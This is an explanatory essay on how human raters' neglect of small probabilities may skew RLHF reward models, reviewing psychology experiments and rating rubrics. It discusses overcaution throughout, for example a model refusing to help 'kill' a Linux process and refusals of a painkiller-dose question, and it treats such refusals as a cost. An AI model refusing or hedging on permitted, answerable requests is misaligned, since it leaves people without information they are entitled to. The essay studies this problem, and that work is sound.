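# Probability Neglect in Human Raters of AI Outputs and Its Effect on Reward Models

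## How human ratings train a model, and what it means to neglect probability

Probability neglect is the habit of judging a possible outcome by how good or bad it is, with little regard to how likely it is. The term comes from Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002), which discusses how people and governments respond to hazards such as toxic waste and air crashes. Developers train language models partly on the judgements of raters, who compare a model's outputs and pick the better one. If raters react to a frightening outcome without considering how often it would happen, their choices could train a model to guard against rare, vivid failures more than those failures warrant.

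Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a common painkiller an adult can safely take in a day. One output gives the limit, warns that some cold remedies contain the same drug, and explains what to do after taking too much. The other declines and suggests asking a pharmacist. A rater can see that the first is more useful, but thinks of one reader who wants the number in order to exceed it, and picks the refusal.

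That choice might be right, depending on how likely the answer is to cause harm that a refusal would have prevented, and how much everyone else loses by not getting an answer. A rater who pictured only the one reader has considered neither. Refusing also has risks, since some people will guess at the dose. OpenAI (2025), in the Model Spec, its written rules for model behaviour, lists incorrect medication dosages among the harms a model can cause by mistake, and recommends giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. It treats harm from obeying a dangerous request as a separate and harder problem, because helping the user then conflicts directly with preventing harm, and the painkiller question doesn't clearly belong to either category.

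### From one choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into model behaviour. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe. A developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and samples several outputs for the same prompt. Raters say which they prefer. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences by giving any output a single score. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model so that its outputs score well. In this last stage, the original model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs.

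The best-documented early example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine outputs at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so a modest amount of human work produces many comparisons. The rankings covered about 33,000 prompts. The final stage used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model alone scored the policy's outputs. Any habit of judgement the reward model had learned from the contractors therefore applied to outputs that none of them had read.

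The step from choices to scores usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It takes the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B to be a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here *r* is the score. If the refusal scores 2 and the painkiller answer scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that raters will choose the refusal about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give an even split. Only the gap matters, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

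Training works in reverse, starting with the raters' choices and looking for scores that make them probable. The developer does this by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each choice. When a rater picks the refusal and the reward model scores it one point higher than the answer, the loss is 0.31. If the model scores the answer one point higher instead, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the refusal's score and lowers the answer's. With enough raters, if 73 of every 100 choose the refusal, the gap settles near 1.

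This formula is popular, but it is not entirely clear why it should suit comparisons of text. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that it was built for matching players in games, and that in language-model data each output is compared with only a few of the possible alternatives.

Training data keeps only part of a rater's judgment. Some interfaces let raters say how strongly they prefer one output, but developers usually reduce this to a win or loss before training, as Lambert notes in the web edition's chapter on preference data. A win shows that the rater preferred one output to the other, not that the output was good. It also doesn't record the rater's reasoning, so a rater who carefully estimated the chance of misuse and one who merely recoiled at the idea contribute the same data point if they choose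 the same output.

In the last stage the developer does not simply let the policy chase the highest score. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a policy pushed hard enough will find outputs that score well and read badly. So the developer subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting model, called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The policy is trained to maximise

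$$\text{average score} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the starting model}$$

where β sets the strength of the charge. Say the starting model refuses the painkiller question 10% of the time, and the refusal scores one point more than the answer. Raising refusals to 50% lifts the average score by 0.4. The KL divergence for that move is about 0.51, so with β at 0.1 the charge is 0.05 and the move pays off easily. With β at 1 the charge is 0.51, more than the gain, and the policy will settle for a smaller shift. The raters' choices set the direction of the change, then, and β limits how far it goes.

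The prompts matter as well as the choices. Many are ordinary requests, while others are red-team prompts, which people write to provoke a failure. Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected the two kinds separately at the AI company Anthropic. In one set of conversations, workers asked for help and chose the more helpful response at each step. In the other, they tried to draw out something harmful and chose the more harmful response. Because their job in the second set was to find out whether the model could fail, they had no reason to consider how often a real user would write such prompts.

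If a developer makes a model too cautious, the model will refuse or hedge on requests that are safe to answer, which is called over-refusal. Lambert gives the example of an early chat model that refused to help "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a computer program, saying that one should not harm living beings. That model reacted to an alarming word. The painkiller case is harder because the danger is real and only its likelihood is in doubt.

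### Human ratings in 2026

The InstructGPT recipe is now several generations old, and human comparisons are one of several inputs to training. According to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book, a single human preference costs at least a dollar and sometimes more than ten, while a judgement from an AI grader (a model that does the rater's job) costs less than a cent. Developers often send most comparisons to AI graders and the difficult ones to people. They also rely heavily on written rules. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, an AI grader compares outputs using a written principle. Other developers use rubrics, which are checklists of weighted criteria drawn up for each prompt. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

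Nobody outside the leading companies knows the exact mix of human and AI judgements behind their latest models. Lambert does not think AI feedback has replaced human data, and he expects larger training efforts to keep needing human data. His rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but not very biased, whereas AI ratings are consistent but more biased. Probability neglect would be an exception, because a habit that most raters share is a bias that collecting more ratings does not average out.

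Using rules and AI graders instead of human raters may not remove the problem either, because people write the rules. In one rubric format that Lambert reproduces, each criterion has a title, a description and a weight for its importance, but no separate entry for how likely the harm is. Someone writing a rubric can let dread of an outcome influence the weight, just as a rater can let it influence a choice.

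### What counts as neglecting probability

To say that a rater gives a harm too much weight, we need a standard for the right weight. The usual standard is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Lambert traces the idea, in *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book, to the *Port-Royal Logic*. This French textbook of 1662 advises anyone trying to avoid an evil to consider its probability as well as the evil itself.

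Suppose a useful answer to the painkiller question is worth 1 unit more to the person asking than a refusal, and an overdose is a loss of 10,000 units (both numbers are invented). Expected harm is severity multiplied by harm likelihood, which is the chance that an output, once produced, leads to real harm. If the harm likelihood is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is 10 units and the rater should prefer the refusal. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is 0.1 units and the rater should prefer the answer. The preference should change at 1 in 10,000, but a rater who neglects probability reacts the same way above and below that threshold.

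Sunstein writes that large differences in probability often do change what people do, but when strong feelings are involved, they change it far less than the standard theory predicts. This is a more moderate claim than the term "probability neglect" suggests. He adds that people can also make the opposite error and treat a real risk as if it did not exist. Neglect therefore need not always make raters cautious, and a rater might approve an answer that is likely to cause harm because nothing in it seems frightening.

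Several other attitudes, including risk aversion, can look like probability neglect. Sunstein imagines people who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900. The expected loss is only 90 cents, but they may pay that much because they hate large losses. If the same people would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of that loss, when the expected loss is under a cent, risk aversion can't explain why the price stayed the same after the risk fell a hundredfold.

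Probability weighting is a milder distortion, in which people treat a stated probability as larger or smaller than it is but still respond to it. It is part of prospect theory, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. A rater might treat 1 in 100,000 as 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 400. Both risks look too big, but the larger still looks much larger. Sunstein and Zeckhauser note another difference in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*. Nothing in the 1979 theory, they write, indicates that the weights would change dramatically with the kind of risk or how it is described. In their account of neglect, the emotional force of an outcome can crowd out attention to its probability.

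A rater might also simply dislike harm more, judging an overdose to be as bad as losing 10 million units rather than 10,000. For that person the break-even point is 1 in 10 million, so refusing is correct at both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. This makes neglect hard to detect in ordinary rating data. A single preference for refusal is consistent with every attitude described here, and even preferring refusal at two very different probabilities is consistent with both neglect and a strong but consistent aversion to harm. Distinguishing the two would require testing the rater over a wide range of probabilities or measuring how strongly they prefer the refusal, and binary choices on unrelated prompts do neither.

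It is debatable whether raters should be judged by expected value. Calculating it requires probabilities, and Sunstein concedes that when people cannot assign any, they may do well to focus on the worst case. A rater who has no data on who is asking can fairly claim to be partly in that position. A more basic doubt is whether raters' preferences are consistent enough for the standard to apply. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of consistency will choose as if maximising the expected value of some measure of utility. Lambert argues that the preferences in RLHF obey essentially none of these rules, since they drift over time, depend on framing, and can even be circular. Expected value also requires weighing different harms against each other, and no formula settles how many inconvenienced readers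 equal one overdose.

These objections make it hard to name the correct weight for a given harm. They are less effective against the weaker claim that a harm should count for less when there is good reason to think it a hundred times less likely. Someone who rejects even that claim, and always goes by the worst case, will find a reason to reject almost any medical answer.

### Two questions in one

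Whether ratings give rare failures too much weight depends partly on a psychological question, whether raters neglect probability when they judge outputs. Ouyang and colleagues offer an early hint that the task encourages this. They first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower yes-or-no items, such as whether the output contains violent content or gives harmful advice. These are easier to answer, but they record only what is in the text, not how likely it is to hurt anyone. The raters therefore had little information from which to estimate the probability of harm, though this doesn't show that they neglected it.

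The other question is whether the error in raters' choices carries over to the trained policy. Some of it should average out. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model had plenty of individual variation to average over. But averaging would not remove the effect of alarm that most raters feel at the same kind of output.

The two questions can have different answers. Raters may neglect probability but do little damage if they follow instructions that override the instinct. While training their model, for example, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful. Conversely, raters may judge likelihood quite well, but the developer may still make the model overcautious by filling the training data with red-team prompts.

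## What experiments show about small probabilities and strong feelings

Most evidence of probability neglect comes from experiments in which psychologists vary the chance of an outcome and measure how much people's choices change. The participants were not rating AI outputs, but they faced a simpler version of the painkiller question, because only the likelihood of the outcome differed.

### Kisses and electric shocks

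*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) reports the best-known experiments. In one, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. One group imagined that they were certain to get their choice, and the other imagined that they had a 1% chance of getting it. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, compared with 70% when the chance was 1%.

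Neither expected value nor ordinary prospect theory can explain this reversal. Cutting the chance from 100% to 1% reduces the value of both prizes by the same factor, so people should still prefer the same one. That holds even if people treat 1% as 4%, as long as they do so for both prizes. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that how people distort probabilities depends on the outcome. They argued that when an outcome is affect-rich, meaning it arouses strong feeling, people care a lot about whether it is possible and whether it is certain, but less about differences among the probabilities in between.

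They also tried an unpleasant outcome. Participants said how much they would pay to avoid an experiment that might give them a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", or one that might cost them $20. Sunstein gives the median answers:

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

When the chance was 99%, people would pay less to avoid the shock than to avoid the penalty, but when it was 1%, they would pay seven times as much to avoid the shock. Fear of a shock is closer to a rater's dread of an overdose than desire for a kiss is. But the shock was hypothetical, and each person saw only one probability, so people asked about a 1% chance couldn't notice that they were offering nearly as much as people asked about a 99% chance.

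### The failed replication

Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) put the kiss question to 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated 28 published psychology findings. The kiss was chosen by 47% of people when the chance of getting it was 1%, and by 51% when it was certain. The effect size *d*, which measures the difference between groups in standard deviations, was −0.08, compared with 0.74 in the original study. The minus sign means the effect went slightly in the opposite direction.

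A sample that large makes an effect of the original size unlikely. The original result was also fragile. Each group had only 20 people, 14 of whom chose the kiss in one group and 7 in the other, and the 95% confidence interval for *d* ran from just above zero to 1.74.

Klein and colleagues retested the kiss study but not the shock study, so their failure to replicate the kiss result does not refute probability neglect. The failure still matters for the shock result, because Rottenstreich and Hsee used the same theory to explain both.

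A similar finding about pleasant outcomes also failed to replicate when a later team tested it. *Money does not stink* (Von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne, 2020) describes the original 2006 experiment, in which people who could see and smell freshly baked cookies gambled for them equally often at high and low odds. People who had only read about the cookies gambled more when the odds were better. Both failed replications therefore concern things people want, and the shock study appears not to have been retested on the scale of Many Labs 2.

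### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein tried a more realistic question on 83 law students at the University of Chicago. They stated the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, choosing from seven amounts between $0 and "$800 or more". The risk was 1 in 1,000,000 for some and 1 in 100,000 for others. Half the groups read only that the risk was of cancer, while the others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Sunstein and Zeckhauser later put the same questions to students at Harvard Law School. The average offers were:

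| School and description | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 |
| Chicago, vivid | $133 | $241 | 1.8 |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Harvard, vivid | $211 | $250 | 1.2 |

By expected value, the larger risk should be worth about ten times as much. None of the ratios is close to ten, and at both schools the ratio is lower with the vivid description.

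The first of these results is stronger than the second. The Chicago students' response to the tenfold difference in risk was statistically significant, though far too small. The gap between the plain and vivid ratios was not significant, as Sunstein acknowledges. Ratios also make that gap look bigger than it is. In dollars, the higher risk added nearly as much to the average offer with the vivid description ($108) as with the plain one ($123). The vivid wording raised the average offer by similar amounts for both risks, about $62 for the smaller and $47 for the larger, perhaps because some students thought they were paying to avoid a worse death.

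At Harvard the contrast is much sharper, but the groups were small, with as few as 13 students. In a group that size, one person choosing $800 instead of $0 raises the average by about $62. The Harvard chapter also gives medians for Chicago that don't match Sunstein's original table.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) put the conclusion more strongly in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, reporting that willingness to pay to eliminate the vividly described risk did not vary across the tenfold difference. But the groups answering the arsenic question were small, so failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none. In a second experiment, they found that the price people demanded for accepting a painful shock did not vary between a 1% and a 100% chance. This result is striking because, according to von Helversen and colleagues, the shocks were real. However, no comparison group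 faced a loss of money, so the experiment cannot show that strong feeling was responsible.

### Small risks that frighten nobody

People also respond weakly to differences between small probabilities when they have little reason to feel strongly. Sunstein describes a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered to pay the same amount for insurance, on average, whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000,000. Each participant saw only one of these figures. Most people know that a risk of 1 in 100,000 is worse than a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, but either one is hard to judge on its own and just sounds small.

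Showing people several risks at once doesn't fully correct probability neglect. In a British study of road injuries, participants would pay only 20% more for a risk reduction that was three times as large. In an earlier survey, more than 40% of respondents offered the same amount despite a large difference in the risk of death.

This insensitivity can also lead people to do too little. When researchers offered insurance against unlikely losses, many participants treated any risk below some threshold as zero and would pay almost nothing, but above it they would pay far more than the expected loss. In another study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. They neglected how many trips a person takes in a lifetime.

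Strong feelings may further weaken people's response to differences in probability. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which makes people angry at whoever caused it, with reactions to radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. For nuclear waste, people responded the same way to a risk of 1 in 100,000 as to 1 in 1,000,000. When the risks were equal, they saw nuclear waste as much more threatening than radon, a difference about as large as the effect of a 4,000-fold change in risk.

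However, people don't always act in proportion to their alarm. In a study of risky investments that Sunstein cites, changing the probability of a loss changed the price people would pay but had little effect on how worried they said they were. A rater might likewise feel equally alarmed by two outputs and still judge them differently.

### How much a distorted probability weighs

Prospect theory gives a precise version of the milder error, probability weighting. In the 1992 version of the theory, Tversky and Kahneman replaced the probability *p* of an outcome with a decision weight:

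$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is somewhat below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.69 for losses.

Take a 1% chance. Raising 0.01 to the power 0.69 gives 0.042, and raising 0.99 to the same power gives 0.993. Their sum is 1.035, which becomes 1.051 when raised to the power 1/0.69. Dividing 0.042 by 1.051 gives a weight of 0.040, so people treat 1% as if it were about 4%. Smaller probabilities come out as follows:

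| Stated probability | Weight | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 in 100 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 in 1,000 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17 in 10,000 | 17 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 35 in 100,000 | 35 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 72 in 1,000,000 | 72 |

The overstatement grows as the risk shrinks, but at this end of the scale, cutting the probability tenfold still cuts the weight about fivefold. Under full neglect, the weight in the middle column would be the same in every row.

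In the painkiller example, a rater going by expected value would switch from preferring a refusal to preferring an answer once the risk fell below 1 in 10,000. A rater who weights probabilities by this formula would switch at about 1 in 630,000, so even a distortion described as mild makes the threshold about 63 times lower. This rater would still approve the answer at 1 in 1,000,000, while one who neglects probability completely would prefer a refusal however small the risk.

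These figures for tiny risks are extrapolated, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve to choices about money by 25 graduate students, with no probability below 1%. The insurance results suggest that real behaviour near zero is less smooth than the curve, with some people overreacting and others treating the risk as zero.

The curve does help show what is unusual about the shock study. If people pay in proportion to the weight, they should pay 24 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance. They paid 18 times as much for the $20 penalty, which is fairly close, but only 1.4 times as much for the shock. The formula would need a γ of about 0.08 to produce a ratio of 1.4, and it fails at such low values because the weight no longer rises steadily with the probability. By the same reasoning, ordinary weighting roughly predicts the responses to the plain arsenic question at Harvard,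 where the observed ratio was 4.1 and the predicted ratio 4.9, but not the responses to the vivid one.

### Do people ignore the probability or distort it?

Rottenstreich and Hsee thought that strong feelings bend the weighting curve further, while Sunstein thought that feelings can stop people from thinking about probability. *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) reports three studies, with 40, 80 and 96 students, that tested whether people ignore probability.

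In the first and third studies, students first stated how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, such as fever and memory loss. They then chose between pairs of drugs, for example one with a 15% chance of causing fever and another with a 10% chance of causing insomnia. In a matching set of choices, the researchers replaced each side effect with a loss of the amount the student would pay to avoid it. Someone who would pay 20 francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia chose between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25.

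If only the value of the outcomes mattered, students should have chosen the same way both times. They reversed their choice 46% of the time in the first study and 43% in the third. Pachur and colleagues then checked whether each student's choices better matched expected value or minimax, a rule that ignores probability and picks the option whose worst outcome is less bad. In the third study, minimax was the better match for 21% of students for choices about money and 76% for choices about drugs.

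Two details weaken this evidence of neglect. First, students in the third study still looked at the probabilities when choosing between drugs, though less often than when choosing for money. The study hid the information behind boxes that they had to click. For money, they opened the outcomes and the probabilities about 5.5 times each per choice. For drugs, they opened the outcomes 4.5 times and the probabilities 4.0 times. Second, expected value is an easy model to outperform. When Pachur and colleagues compared minimax with prospect theory, the two described the drug choices about equally well.

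In *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) had 82 participants make 44 choices about money and 44 about drugs, enough to fit prospect theory to each individual. Among the participants who saw side effects without prices attached, prospect theory best described the money choices of 95%. For the drug choices, minimax was best for 31% and prospect theory for 29%. Neither rule described the choices of the remaining 40% better than random guessing.

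People seem to differ in how they treat probability when an outcome upsets them. Some behave as if they ignore it, others still use it but in a distorted way, and a large group fits neither model. Averaging over all of them would produce a flattened weighting curve that describes few of them well.

Suter and colleagues also found that people were more cautious about side effects at every probability, which is different from being insensitive to probability. Someone who looked only at the final choices could easily mistake this general caution for neglect. In their version of the formula, one parameter sets how curved the weighting function is and another raises or lowers the whole function. Both changed when participants switched from money to drugs. Because of the extra parameter, their values of γ cannot be compared with 0.69.

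A fair objection to all these studies is that side effects differ from money in more than the feelings they arouse. For example, a sum of money is easier to multiply by a probability than "insomnia" is. To try to address this, Suter and colleagues showed half the participants their own price next to each side effect, which made no detectable difference. They also compared outcomes of the same kind, and found that people were less sensitive to probability for upsetting losses of money than for milder ones. The more upsetting losses were also larger, so this doesn't completely isolate the effect of feeling. *The Neural Basis of Risky Choice with Affective Outcomes* (Suter, Pachur and colleagues, 2015), a brain-imaging study of 23 people, again found lower sensitivity for side effects than for matched losses.

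Pleasant outcomes again seem to differ from unpleasant ones. In the second study by Pachur and colleagues, students chose between chances of winning hotel extras such as a massage or a sea view. They often reversed their choices when money replaced the prizes, but the fitted weighting curve was no more distorted for the prizes than for the money. This fits the failure to reproduce the kiss result.

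### When the shock or the smell is real

Nearly all of this evidence comes from imagined outcomes, but von Helversen and colleagues used real ones. They had 60 students in Geneva smell eight unpleasant odours, including old socks and faeces, and say how much they would pay to avoid smelling each again for a minute. The students then chose between gambles with odours and matching gambles with money, knowing that the researchers would carry out one of their decisions at the end.

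The analysis covered the 48 students who had put usable prices on enough of the odours. They chose the option with the better expected value 77% of the time for money and 69% for odours, and they were less sensitive to probability for odours. Von Helversen and colleagues checked whether the odour choices were just more random and found no sign that they were. However, the students' weighting of probabilities for odours looked much like what other researchers usually find for money, and their money choices were unusually sensitive to probability.

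Among earlier studies with real outcomes, von Helversen and colleagues count four that agree with the hypothetical ones, two that found no effect and one that found the opposite. Two further studies gave people real electric shocks. In one, *A shocking experiment* (2007), Berns, Capra, Moore and Noussair found clear probability weighting, but the curve was close to the usual one for money. If dread of a real shock made people ignore its probability, the curve should have been much flatter. However, participants in the shock studies got feedback after every choice, and repeated exposure may have reduced their dread.

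Markiewicz and Kubińska (2015), in *Information Use Differences in Hot and Cold Risk Processing*, found something closer to the opposite of probability neglect. Their participants turned over cards to collect points, knowing how many of the 32 cards carried a large loss. In the calm version they decided in advance how many cards to turn. In the exciting version they turned them one at a time and saw each result. People in the calm version used all the information, while those in the exciting version relied mostly on the probability of a loss and paid less attention to its size. Losing points is hardly frightening, so this result may apply more to excitement than to fear, but it is evidence against the idea that any emotion makes people neglect probability.

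### Learning about a risk by experience

In most of these experiments, participants read the probabilities. People who learn about a risk by sampling outcomes tend to make the opposite error and give rare events too little weight. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap.

In a classic 2004 paper, *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev gave one group a description of each gamble. Another group saw only two unlabelled buttons. Each click showed one outcome, and they could click as often as they liked before making a choice that counted. In one problem, the options were a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Most people who read the description took the certain loss, while most of those who had sampled took the gamble.

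Much of the explanation is that small samples often miss rare events. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a large loss has a 48% chance of never seeing that loss. If a model fails once in 10,000 outputs, even a person who reads 1,000 of them has a 90% chance of seeing no failure. The roughly 10% of readers who do see one will tend to think that failures are more common than they are.

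In 2018, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig published a meta-analysis of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They found a robust gap between choices based on described probabilities and choices based on experience, although its size depended on the kind of problem. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained even when people had seen rare events about as often as their true probabilities predicted.

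These studies mostly used money or points, so it is less clear what happens when the rare event is frightening. Von Helversen and colleagues cite one 2016 study in which people were less sensitive to probability for outcomes that evoked strong feelings, even after learning the odds by experience. So experience may not cancel the effect of strong feelings, and it may reduce the weight people give to a disaster only if they have not already pictured it.

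### Why probability weighting happens

Recent work suggests that probability weighting may have little to do with risk. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea asked people to value sets of boxes containing different amounts of money. In one version, participants received the contents of one box drawn at random. In the other, they received the average of all the boxes, so the payment was certain and they only had to calculate it. People made much the same errors in both versions, and seemed to overweight "rare" boxes even when no chance was involved.

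If Oprea is right, much of what looks like an attitude to small probabilities is a mistake people make when a calculation is hard. They avoid the work and give an answer somewhere in the middle, so they overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. This would make human ratings less reliable, since judging a long answer from a chatbot is harder than valuing 100 boxes. But in a 2025 comment, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu argued that many participants had misunderstood the instructions, and that those who understood them showed the usual pattern for real gambles but not for certain payments.

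Another explanation is attention. Zilker and Pachur (2022), in *Toward an attentional turn in research on risky choice*, report that people who spent less time looking at probabilities had more distorted weighting curves. They also simulated a decision-maker who treats every probability correctly but looks at one option more than the other. When they fitted prospect theory to the simulated choices, the weighting curve was still distorted.

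This makes the dispute between neglect and distortion look less fundamental, because a person who glances at the probability and one who never looks at it may differ only in degree. It also means that we can't tell how someone made a choice from the shape of a fitted curve. As Zilker and Pachur point out, people who ignore probabilities and people who don't understand them can make very similar choices, although they would need different kinds of help.

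### How firm the findings are

The firmest result is that people who read about small probabilities respond to differences between them much less than they should. Researchers have found this in insurance, road safety and drinking water, and the effect does not depend on fear. The description–experience gap is also well established, at least for money.

Strong feelings probably make people even less sensitive to the probability of something unpleasant, though this is less certain. The studies of side effects and odours, which matched values carefully, support it. However, their samples were small and mostly students, several of the papers come from the same research group, and the results with real shocks conflict. The evidence for pleasant outcomes is poor, and the kiss study should no longer count as support.

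The claim that people ignore probability completely is the least secure. It rests on a shock experiment that has not been repeated on a large scale, some very small groups of law students, and a study by Suter and colleagues in which a rule that ignores probability best described roughly one in three participants' choices about side effects. A reasonable guess is that a vivid harm makes some people ignore its probability and many others give that probability too little weight. Even the evidence for this guess comes mainly from people who were shown the exact probability, which raters of AI outputs almost never are.

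## Which probabilities a rater has to judge

More than one probability affects how good an AI output is, and a rater doesn't have to judge all of them. For the painkiller question, they include the chance that the model states the wrong dose and the chance that an answer, right or wrong, leads to someone getting hurt. Raters also judge whole conversations and long pieces of work by AI agents, where a good result may be partly due to luck. Raters can neglect probability much more easily in some of these judgements than in others.

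### How often the model fails

The failure rate is how often a model produces a failing output in a given kind of use. Suppose a model gets the painkiller dose wrong once in 1,000 answers, and a developer collects 10,000 comparisons of two answers each. Because the answers are sampled from the model, raters will see wrong doses about as often as the model produces them, in about 20 of the 20,000 answers. A rater who spots one should pick the other answer, and can do so without knowing the failure rate.

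For the same reason, raters can't neglect this probability. However much they dread an overdose, there are only 20 bad answers for them to reject. If 50 raters share the work equally, about two thirds of them will never see a wrong dose. In the experiments on learning by experience, people who missed a rare event in this way gave it too little weight. But the reward model learns from all 50 raters together, so it still gets all 20 cases.

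This argument assumes that the prompts resemble real use, but a developer who adds red-team prompts will raise the number of failures whatever the raters do. It also assumes that raters judge each comparison separately. A rater who has just caught a wrong dose may distrust the next 50 answers too, so one failure could affect many ratings.

Research on forecasting gives some reason to expect this. In *Algorithm Aversion*, first circulated in 2014, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. But in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, though these participants had not just watched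 the algorithm fail.

It is unclear how far this applies to rating text. The forecasting errors were ordinary, not frightening. A rater who distrusts the model in general would also probably mark both of its answers down equally, which leaves the choice between them unchanged. The distrust would matter mainly when one output is a refusal, since a refusal can't contain a wrong dose.

### How likely an output is to cause harm

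Harm likelihood is different because the rater sees the output but not what the reader does with it. Suppose someone who claims to be locked out asks how to open a front door without the key. To estimate the chance that an answer leads to a burglary, a rater would have to make up three figures, as I have here: the share of people asking who are burglars (1 in 100), the share of those burglars who couldn't find the method elsewhere (1 in 10), and the share of that group who would go through with the burglary (1 in 5). Multiplying these gives 1 in 5,000.

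If helping is worth 1 unit and a burglary does 1,000 units of harm, a 1 in 5,000 chance of burglary has an expected harm of 0.2 units. A rater going by expected value therefore prefers the answer, and would prefer a refusal only if the chance exceeded 1 in 1,000. A rater who distorts probabilities along Tversky and Kahneman's curve, with γ at 0.69, treats 1 in 5,000 as about 1 in 360. The weighted harm is then 2.8 units, so this rater prefers the refusal. A rater who neglects probability prefers the refusal whenever burglary comes to mind, whether the chance is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 5 million.

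The gap between the first two raters grows with the severity of the harm, though the lower rows are again extrapolations:

| Cost of the harm, if helping is worth 1 | Expected-value rater refuses above | Rater with γ = 0.69 refuses above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 780 | 8 times |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 22 times |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 630,000 | 63 times |
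| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500,000,000 | 500 times |

If 10,000 people ask about the door, answering them all provides 10,000 units of benefit and leads to about two burglaries, which do 2,000 units of harm. A model that always refuses gives up a net benefit of 8,000 units. A rater who never thinks of burglary makes the opposite error, and will approve the answer even if the chance of harm is 1 in 50, when the expected harm is 20 times the benefit.

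Misestimating a probability is different from neglecting it. Suppose a rater sincerely guesses that the likelihood of harm is 1 in 500, when it is actually 1 in 5,000. The rater is right to prefer the refusal given that guess, and would switch to the answer on learning the true figure. A rater who neglects probability would still prefer the refusal.

### What researchers ask raters

Published rating tasks often leave out the likelihood of harm. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), raters scored the harmfulness of model outputs on a five-point scale, producing more than 80,000 ratings over two phases. The levels range from no harm to severe and possibly irreversible harm, and they describe how bad the harm would be but not how likely it is.

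*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the potential harm of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, imagining that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate response. A question about the weather marked 0, and a question about trafficking children marked 100, the maximum potential harm. Raters placed the other prompts according to their own values. One person could reasonably score the worst thing that might happen and another what would probably happen, and a reader couldn't tell from the scores which they had done.

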